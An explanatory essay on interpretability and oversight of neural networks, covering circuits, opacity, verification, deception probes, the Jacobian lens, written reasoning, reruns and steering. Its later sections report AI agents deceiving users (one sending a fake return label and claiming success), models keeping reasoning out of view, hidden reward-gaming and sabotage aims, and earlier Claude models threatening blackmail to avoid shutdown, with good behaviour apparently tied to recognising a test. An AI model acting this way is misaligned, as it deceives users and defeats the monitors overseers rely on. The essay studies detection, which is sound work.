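At most two arrows on a sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of arrows that are nearly at right angles, so any two interfere little. To find the directions a network uses, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. They then label each direction by looking at the text that activates it most. Many of the labels look sensible,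 but the directions depend partly on how long a list the researchers allow, the sum never exactly matches the original activations, and a label based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones.

### Different weights, same answers

Another obstacle is that networks can do the same task in different ways. Some of the differences are trivial, such as the rescaling that turned the exclusive-or network's whole numbers into decimals like 0.37 and −5.41. Ten units in one layer can also be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders without changing the network's output, as long as their connections move with them. These variations make it hard to compare two networks number by number, but the same explanation fits all of them.

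It is more serious when two networks reach the same answers by different methods. Here is another exclusive-or network:

d1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

d2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = d1 + d2

This network gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, just like the earlier network. But the earlier network's output depends on the sum of the inputs, while this one's depends on the difference between them. Given 3 and 0, the earlier network outputs −1 and this one outputs 3. Testing only the four standard inputs would never distinguish the two networks, but someone reading the weights would notice the difference within a minute.

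Access helps here, at least when the networks are tiny. *Same behavior, different mechanism* notes that researchers have already seen networks with similar training carry out different algorithms. We therefore can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another that does the same task, even if both were trained the same way.

### One network, many explanations

Even for one fixed set of weights, researchers may find several explanations that pass all their tests. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedures inside a trained network, and much of the work consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that still produces some behaviour after researchers remove the rest.

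Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit within it, and 85 circuits got all the answers right on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates such as "and" and "or", and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

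They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that compute exclusive or from simpler gates and searching the network for units that could act as each gate. To test a match, they changed the value of a gate in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 different placements.

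There may be so many valid accounts partly because the task was easy, since a wrong account has few chances to fail when there are only four basic inputs. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid accounts, although there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that these networks are far from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why.

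Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two equally small explanations that a symmetry of the network turns into each other. Any preference that respects this symmetry must rank them equally.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from real, though small, language models. It tested five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights on a task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, later gets A B C again, and should continue with D. An automatic search, run on common words, rare words and frequencies in between, found 75 circuits. The circuits looked different for words of different frequency, but those found with one group of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared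 by most of the groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same group of words returned different circuits. Someone who looked only at the differences between circuits could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the models handle rare words by a separate mechanism.

The researchers also tested their method on small networks that did use different parts for two different rules, and it detected the difference. They conclude that the search was sampling from many interchangeable descriptions of one computation. If that is typical, the multiplicity is mostly harmless, because the descriptions can all be correct. They caution that the comparison could miss very small differences and did not examine differences inside a component.

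*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its own circuits, which changed with analysis choices that were all defensible and were not functionally interchangeable. It considers explanations that a company might file as evidence. A regulator who receives one circuit could not tell that another competent analyst would have submitted a different one. Both papers may well be right about the circuits they studied. For now, whoever presents a circuit as the explanation should show that other reasonable choices lead to an equivalent one.

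### Which property makes networks opaque?

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines five features that are often thought to make neural networks opaque. Size is the number of weights. Continuity means that the network works with smoothly varying numbers instead of symbols, and nonlinearity means that its output doesn't change in proportion to its inputs. Instrumentality means that its hidden units don't stand for anything anyone has defined. Incrementality means that the network is trained on small batches of data, in an order that affects the result.

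He also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its training data produced its weights.

Søgaard tests each of the five properties by adding it to a model that people agree is transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to follow, so nonlinearity isn't enough. Naive Bayes, a simple method that combines a probability for each piece of evidence, is continuous and also easy to follow when small. Adding a hidden variable doesn't make a small model opaque either, since people have no trouble using mass as shorthand for volume times density. But no one could follow a decision tree with a million branches. Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity,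 and that incrementality is sufficient for training-opacity unless the method reaches the same result in any order. Even when a network has only two weights, their values may depend on millions of examples in a forgotten sequence.

Appel and Haken's map-colouring program shows, though, that a large system need not be opaque. Size seems to prevent understanding only when no short description covers the whole system, so the question is again whether such a description exists. Søgaard's own remedy fits this reading. He compares explaining a network to summarising a book, where a shorter summary is easier to take in but less faithful because it leaves out more.

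He also proposes the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. The tiny networks studied by Méloux and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. A patient person could trace every step in one of them and would still find thousands of incompatible accounts of which logic gates it uses. Whether that person knows why the network gives its answers depends on whether a complete trace is enough.

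Stein and Raidl are more pessimistic about training than Søgaard, who thinks a full record of the training history would at least make the origin of the weights accessible, though very difficult to summarise. Stein and Raidl deny that lack of access is the obstacle. They blame the resemblance between training and complex natural systems such as the weather. One feature of these systems is sensitivity to starting conditions, which they illustrate with a rule used in population biology. The rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. The rule is completely transparent, but hardly anyone could predict that difference without doing the arithmetic.

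Stein and Raidl find three features of this kind in training:

- The starting weights matter. In one experiment they cite, a network learned or failed to learn depending only on the spread of the random numbers from which it started.
- Every weight influences the gradient, and the gradient then changes every weight. This feedback makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change.
- The data matter in ways that people can't foresee. In another study they cite, altering a single training image too slightly for anyone to see changed the network's predictions on 16 out of 30 test images.

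Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiments on starting weights compare different methods of choosing them, not tiny changes to individual weights, and whether switching methods counts as a small change is a matter of judgement. Chaotic details also don't rule out useful, coarser knowledge. Stein and Raidl note that biologists can write equations for the numbers of predators and prey without following each animal, and suggest looking for the right coarse description of training. But they make a good case that a complete recording would not be an explanation.

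### What theory rules out

Some writers draw stronger conclusions from mathematics, usually citing Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program will print "hello". Given any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" only if P finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

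The theorem doesn't rule out understanding a particular neural network. It is about all programs at once, including those that may run forever, and people can often prove things about individual programs. A single pass through a network always finishes. A computer also stores each number with a limited number of digits, so a given network has a finite but enormous set of possible inputs, and in principle somebody could try them all.

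There are better ways to check a network's behavior than trying every input. Take the question of whether the original exclusive-or network can ever output more than 1 when its inputs are between 0 and 1. Mathematically, there are infinitely many such inputs, so testing them one by one could not settle it. But each hidden unit is either on (above zero) or off, so we can check the cases instead. Call the sum of the inputs s. When h2 is off, s is at most 1 and the output is s. When h2 is on, s is at least 1 and the output is 2 − s. The output therefore never exceeds 1 for any input in the range.

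The maximum number of cases doubles with each added unit. Two units have at most four on-off patterns, but 300 units have up to 2^300, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Computer scientists call the general problem reachability, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) defines as deciding whether some allowed input leads to an output in a specified set. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) sets out the same approach in general form. Guessing which units are on leaves a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. "NP-complete" means that a correct guess is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most experts believe that none exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete even when layers are only four units wide, if there can be many layers.

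The same paper shows that a network of that width can carry out any computation if its output is fed back in as input without limit. The classical impossibility results therefore do apply to such looped networks. A chatbot also feeds its own words back in, but a fixed limit on the length of the text keeps the computation finite.

Without the cut-off at zero, the difficulty disappears. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), questions about a purely linear network reduce to a single linear program. Nonlinearity may not be enough to confuse a person looking at a small model, as Søgaard argues, but it is what makes a large one hard for a computer to check.

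Analyzing a network doesn't necessarily get easier when realistic details are included. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that checking certain properties is PSPACE-hard, which experts believe is beyond NP, for networks whose numbers are rounded to a few bits, as companies often do to save memory. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that for standard layered networks, many questions about explanations stay in the same complexity class when only realistic inputs count. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) constructs a question, based on inputs whose classification survives a change to any single feature, that is NP-hard even for decision trees, which are supposedly transparent.

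All these results concern the worst case. A particular trained network may be much easier to check than the hardest network of its size, although the known exact methods don't scale to the large networks in practical use. Every proof also depends on a specification of what to prove, which faster computers wouldn't provide. "The output never exceeds 1" is easy to write as a mathematical condition, but nobody has such a condition for "the answer is not deceptive".

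Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues showed that no method can do this for every program. They constructed programs whose code always reveals a secret, however someone rewrites it, while running them does not. Access to the code therefore sometimes reveals more than any number of test runs. But the result rules out only a universal method. It may still be possible to hide particular programs, or to hide programs in a weaker sense. In theory, someone could build a neural network whose weights conceal a behaviour from any feasible inspection.

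### How far explanation has got

Ordinary networks are not built to resist inspection, and researchers have explained parts of them. The best-known attempt to explain a commercial model is Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing work. The researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model, designed so that each unit would be active for one recognisable concept, and diagrammed how these concepts influenced one another on a single prompt. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activations with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

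*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A quarter is impressive for a system that nobody designed in detail, but it is much too low to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, since the dangerous part might be in the other three quarters.

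Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its ambitions in the same year. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a probe, a simple classifier that can be built without understanding the network's mechanism. In December it announced a more pragmatic approach. It would judge methods by measurable progress on safety problems and no longer aim mainly to reverse-engineer networks completely.

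More recent work is also mixed. The company Goodfire argued in an essay that many single neurons are already interpretable. In its example, the model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. It answers "Simba" after researchers remove 18 particular neurons, but removing 18 random neurons has little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested how much this kind of demonstration can prove, using smaller models and different groups of neurons. Each group had 12 neurons, few enough to try all 4,096 subsets.

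The first experiment used multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. That result alone does not show that the selected neurons store the model's knowledge of capitals. When Yavuz gave them the values they take on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so the model depended on their signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried anything specific to Paris.

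The second experiment used two-step questions like the riddle, where the model has to get to Simba before it can get to Scar. When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was the intermediate step, the models switched to preferring that answer in 28 of 32 cases. Random neurons never had this effect. But all 12 neurons were rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, four were enough in one model, and seven or eight in the others. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each cause the switch. This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the data. The interventions show that these neurons matter, but "these 12 neurons do it" would be a misleading explanation in most of the cases.

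Optimists can reply that science often starts with rough and partial accounts. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a good explanation as one that compresses observations by exploiting their regularities, and networks that perform well on new inputs must have picked up some regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability also depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If Hanson was right that some systems are just a mass of details, that conjecture may be false for much of what a language model does.

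How much it matters that a network has several incompatible explanations depends on what they are used for. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view that such explanations are all acceptable as long as they help people predict and control the network. That seems right for someone correcting a known fault, because she can check directly whether the correction works. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know how a model will behave in situations no test has covered, because explanations that fit all the evidence so far may predict different behavior there. Anyone with the weights can settle such a disagreement by running the network on an input where the predictions differ, but only after someone has thought of that input.

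## What can be done by reading, copying and rerunning a network

People who hold a network's weights can often learn to recognise one of its internal states before they can explain it. They can also copy the network, restore the exact state it was in before it did something, and rerun it from there as many times as their computing resources allow. The results of reruns are harder to misread than a score meant to detect an internal state, which may track something else.

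### Probes

A probe reads one property, such as whether a statement is false, from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on a few thousand statements that they have already labelled true or false, and save the activations from one layer. They then fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For just two units, it might come out like this:

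total = 2·a1 − a2 − 0.5

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A statement that produces activations of 1.2 and 0.3 has a total of 1.6 and a score of 0.83, so the probe rates it as probably false. Activations of 0.2 and 0.9 give a total of −1 and a score of 0.27. The researchers need labels and activations, but they don't need to know what the two units do. A real probe has thousands of weights, but fitting and running it still takes very little compute.

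Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell whether arguments written by open models were deceptive or honest. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights. They reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90 per cent on versions trained to reason at length. The researchers also found other directions in the activations that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones, about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A successful probe therefore uses one of many possible signals, and its accuracy doesn't show what that signal is.

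von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to find out for eight earlier probes. They had three open models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. (One could object that an actor isn't lying, but a user who reads the answer is misinformed either way.) They measured each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order backwards scores 0.

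On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every true one followed the standard assistant instruction, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same role-play instruction. One probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance, though the scores of a couple of others barely changed.

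Another test paired a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets with two replies, "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful. The one exception had done poorly on the original role-play answers, scoring only 0.20. In most training data, honest answers are also obedient, so a probe trained on that data may track either one.

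von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer wrongly, and it scored about 0.98 with or without the shared instruction. That is a real improvement, but it fixes the confusions they had already thought of. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific confusions almost perfectly and still scored 0.17 when true and false answers shared a role-play instruction. Something else was misleading it, and nobody has identified what.

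*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, in conditions closer to ordinary use. The agents were given errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, with added pressures such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed superior. In one run, an agent had to forward a return label, but the file was unreadable. The agent created a text file with the original filename, sent it, and told the user it had sent the printable label. Another language model judged each run by comparing the agent's report with the log of its actions.

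The researchers in this study replayed transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used the probe to read that model's activations instead of the agents' own. People without the agent's weights can therefore use the method, but it can only detect what another model can pick up from the transcript.

The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, which sounds close to solved. How many of the 37 runs with such claims it caught depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers would accept:

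| False alarms per ordinary turn | False-claim runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 100% |

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones too lax to use. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and the agents took 16 turns on average. If false alarms occur independently across turns, the 1 per cent setting would trigger at least one in about 15 per cent of honest 16-turn runs. The 5 per cent setting, which catches everything, would do so in more than half of them.

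### When the thing to detect is rare

Even a much better detector runs into trouble if what it looks for hardly ever happens. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of true cases and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is a true case. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 are true cases, and the probe catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

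That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 0.9 per cent, are correct. If a company suspended every flagged user, more than 99 per cent of the suspensions would be mistaken.

This problem tends not to show in published results because researchers include many cases of the behaviour being detected in their test sets. In the *AgentDecept* probe test, 37 of 332 runs contained a false claim. On that mix, the detector in the example, unchanged, would be right about 92 per cent of the time when it raised an alarm.

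Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching the last few true cases. If the probe flagged one harmless input in 100,000 and still caught 95 per cent of true cases, about 90 per cent of its alarms would be right. Without such a low false-alarm rate, it makes sense to use the probe as a filter. It reduces a million inputs to about 10,000, which a slower, more resource-intensive check can then examine. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true cases and 100 false alarms would be left, few enough for people to read. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a harmless input that triggers one detector may well trigger another.

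Companies already use probes in this role. Google DeepMind researchers reported in January 2026 that misuse probes were running in public versions of Gemini. They also found that probes that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones.

### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, but other methods turn activations into words without anyone choosing in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced one such method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

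A language model's last step turns the final layer's activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The lens translates activations from earlier layers, then applies the same step to them. To build the translation, the researchers calculate how much a small change to each activation in the earlier layer would change each activation in the final layer, at the current position and later ones. They average the results over a thousand varied prompts to get one table of numbers per layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by its table and applying the model's last step produces a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to output, now or later.

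Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This could be a coincidence, or the model could have represented the word without using it, so Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and left the other activations unchanged. The answer changed to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time. Researchers usually don't run this check on probes, even though a probe can succeed by reading information that the network contains but never uses.

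Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models in which other researchers had planted aims. One model had learned to please the scoring systems used in its training and to hide that it was doing so. These systems supposedly favoured oddities such as chocolate in recipes. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 when the model began a reply, even to unrelated questions like 17 times 23. They never appeared for a comparison model without the planted aim. This is impressive, but the researchers knew which words to count. Most of the list was ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and an investigator who didn't know about the planted aim would have had to pick out "reward" from these.

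Even a word that stands out can be hard to interpret. "Fake" appeared when a model trained to sabotage code began an innocent-looking reply. It also appeared when Claude read search results planted to manipulate it, and when Claude read a contrived test scenario. In the first case the word seems to reflect the model's own intention, and in the others Claude's assessment of what it was reading. The lens produces a list of concepts without showing how they relate, so the list alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

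It can also miss information the model uses, or show information that doesn't matter to the task. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of the line's length. Yet numbers appeared in the readings only when the researchers asked for the count. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings, but replacing it with "French" didn't affect the model's ability to continue in fluent Spanish. The same replacement did change its answer when the researchers asked what language the passage was in.

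*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, contains responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports there that he reproduced its core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false positives and miss some important things. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique reliably helps in any given investigation.

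Some methods produce whole sentences instead of lists. In one design, a network describes a set of activations and a second network reconstructs them from the description alone, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly. Sentences can express how concepts relate, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they carry a greater risk of confabulation, meaning plausible text with no basis in the activations. The swap test is again a sensible defence. If the model is described as planning to rhyme with "fight", changing that part of the activations should change the rhyme.

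### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations, and people can read it without access to the weights if the developer chooses to show it. The model also uses the text as input, so what it has written can affect everything it writes afterwards.

However, the model may do work that it never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The output contained only the sentence, so a monitor reading it would have missed the arithmetic, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

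A model's account of its own methods can also be wrong. Using circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, Claude wrote that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. It gave this explanation after answering, and reasoning written before an answer might be more faithful.

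In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Those models are now old, and the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones, but running the same question twice with a single change is still a good method.

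Written reasoning is probably most trustworthy for problems too long for the model to solve without writing. One pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so the model has to work out a long plan partly in text. For a short decision, such as whether to trust a hint, the model has little need to write anything.

### Putting a network back and changing one thing

To repeat a run exactly, an experimenter needs the weights, the text the model received, and the settings. The software running the model usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the experimenter also needs the starting point of the random-number generator. With all of these restored, the network should produce the same words again. The experimenter can then delete one sentence from the prompt, or stop an agent at its eighth step and have it take a different action, and compare the results.

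Because the software picks words with some randomness, a change to the prompt can affect which words it picks even if the change is unrelated to the behaviour under study. Experimenters therefore run both versions of the prompt many times with different random starting points and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

One of the *AgentDecept* experiments shows why both versions need repeating. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an official-looking notice at the start, and reran them with the notice arriving later. When it came at turn 2, the model deceived the user in only 12 of 23 judged runs. Early notices may be more dangerous, but the researchers had picked these tasks because the model deceived on them, so some drop was likely even if they had changed nothing. They acknowledge that this limits what the result can show.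 Rerunning the original version several times would show how much of the drop was due to the delay. When they set the notice for turn 15, it never arrived in four of the six deceptive runs, so the model evidently didn't always need it to deceive.

Exact repetition is also hard when a company runs a model for many customers at once. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling, and a tiny difference may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random word selection turned off, and got 80 different replies. After they rewrote the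 calculation so that other requests no longer affected the order, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is an engineering obstacle that developers can remove, though the model then runs somewhat slower.

Memory makes rerunning harder. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and a developer may update the weights while a product is in use, so the experimenter also has to save the notes and the right version of the weights. An agent that sends emails or buys things also makes changes that nobody can undo. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the apps, so that every run could begin with the same inbox and orders, but a simulated inbox is also one of the ways a test differs from real use.

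### How many runs are enough

Copying matters most for rare behaviour, which can take many trials to observe. If a model does something on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester therefore needs about 3/p trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, that is about 300,000 trials.

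At one minute per trial, a single copy would need about 208 days to complete 300,000 trials, and a thousand copies would need five hours. Nobody could run this test on a person, because it would take too long and the trials would not be independent. The person would remember earlier trials, get tired, and eventually work out what the test was for. The trials for a network also have to differ from one another, because with random sampling off, the same input gives the same answer every time.

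Used in reverse, the rule also limits what a clean record proves. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among the 472 in *AgentDecept* that the judge could decide, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 3/472, or about 0.6 per cent. Even that upper limit is a little optimistic, since many of the tasks are variants of one another and the judge may have missed some deceptive runs.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The starting assumption works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. If a regulator presumes that a model misbehaves at least once in 100,000 inputs, the developer needs about 300,000 clean trials to overturn the presumption. If the regulator presumes the model is safe, that presumption stands whether the developer runs ten clean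 trials or none.

A widely used model may handle far more inputs than any test includes. A behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs has about a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of 300,000 inputs. If the model then answers 100 million requests a day, the behaviour will occur in about 100 of them.

### Tests that the model can recognise

This arithmetic assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones. Cen and Alur see an advantage in auditors being able to test a system before release, on situations that have not yet arisen, but someone has to think of those situations. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain phrase, and no test includes that phrase, the rate of misbehavior in testing will be zero however many trials the developer runs.

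A language model may also react to signs that a situation is a test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words and reran the scenario, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

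Anthropic concludes that the original good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising the test. The removal might also have disrupted something else, since a pattern for "fictional" presumably has other uses. One way to check is to remove an equal number of unrelated patterns and see whether the threats still appear. Repeating the scenario without removing any patterns could not have shown whether the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

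Researchers can make their scenarios more realistic, or remove from the activations the signs that the model has recognized a test, as Anthropic did. The second approach works only for signs they know how to find. The lens could show "fictional" because the word is in the model's vocabulary, but a model might distinguish tests from real use by some regularity in the formatting that no word describes.

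## What can be done by changing a network from the inside

Developers change networks from the inside all the time, because that is what training does. The rule for each step is short:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Using this rule doesn't require knowing what a weight does for the network. It does require access to the inside of the network, because finding the gradient of a large network from outside would be impractically slow.

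### What the gradient costs

Changing the last weight of the exclusive-or network from −2 to −1 gives it an error of 0.25. Someone who can adjust each of the network's numbers, but can see only the resulting error, can measure the gradient one entry at a time. If she raises the altered weight by 0.001, the error rises by about 0.0005. The ratio, 0.5, is that weight's entry in the gradient. The network has nine numbers, so she needs ten measurements, one with everything unchanged and one for each adjustment. A network with N weights needs N + 1 measurements.

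Backpropagation, the standard method, computes all nine entries of the gradient in one forward and one backward pass. The network's output is already correct for three of the four inputs, so only the input (1, 1) contributes. For that input, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 1 when it should be 0.

1. A small rise in the output would raise the error by 0.5 times as much. That is the entry for the output's bias.
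2. Each weight leading into the output gets 0.5 times the activation it carries, which is 1 for the weight from h1 and 0.5 for the weight from h2.
3. To go back a layer, multiply 0.5 by the weight leading out of each hidden unit. This gives 0.5 for h1 and −0.5 for h2.
4. Both inputs are 1, so the two weights and the bias of h1 each get 0.5, and those of h2 each get −0.5.

Every step uses the network's weights or activations, so a customer who can only send it text can't carry out the procedure.

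The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as the forward pass, so computing the whole gradient takes about as much as three forward passes, however many weights there are. Estimating the gradient of a model with 70 billion weights by nudging them one at a time would take 70 billion forward passes. At a thousandth of a second each, a single training step would take about 2.2 years.

Random search, a simpler method, changes all the weights slightly in a random direction and keeps the change if the error falls. But with 70 billion weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a small random step typically changes the error by about three millionths as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

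These figures somewhat overstate the gradient's advantage for a model that is already mostly trained. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues adapted models with up to 66 billion weights by measuring the error along one random direction at a time, and got results comparable to backpropagation's on many tasks. But they still needed to change the weights, and they started from models trained with backpropagation.

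Often nobody can write down a formula for the error, so developers use a reward instead. Suppose a model writes two replies to the same question, and a person scores them 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so training makes the first reply more likely and the second less likely, each in proportion to its distance from the average. The person supplies only the scores, but the training software uses the gradient to work out how every weight should change. A dog trainer controls only the reward. Pope and Belrose partly base their argument that AI is easy to control on this difference.

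The score doesn't show whether a reply was rated for good or bad reasons. If the first reply got a score of 0.9 because it was flattering to the person who scored it, training makes flattery more likely too.

### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the network runs. Researchers collect activations from text that shows some trait and from text that doesn't, average each set, and subtract:

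direction = mean with the trait − mean without it

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

With two units, the mean activations might be (1.4, 0.2) with the trait and (0.6, 0.8) without it, so the direction is the difference, (0.8, −0.6). If the network is about to produce activations of (0.5, 0.5), steering at a strength of −0.5 changes them to (0.1, 0.8) and should weaken the trait. A positive strength should amplify the trait. The effect stops as soon as the researchers stop adding the direction.

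In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, automated this for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They called the directions persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait to extract its vector. Developers can then use the vector to suppress the trait, or to monitor it much as they would with a probe. Later researchers extracted a pair of vectors for each of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions and found that they could combine the vectors.

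Runjin Chen and colleagues also added the vector for an unwanted trait during further training, then removed it. The model picked up less of the trait than it otherwise would have. Their explanation is that the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, so the training data puts less pressure on the weights to shift that way.

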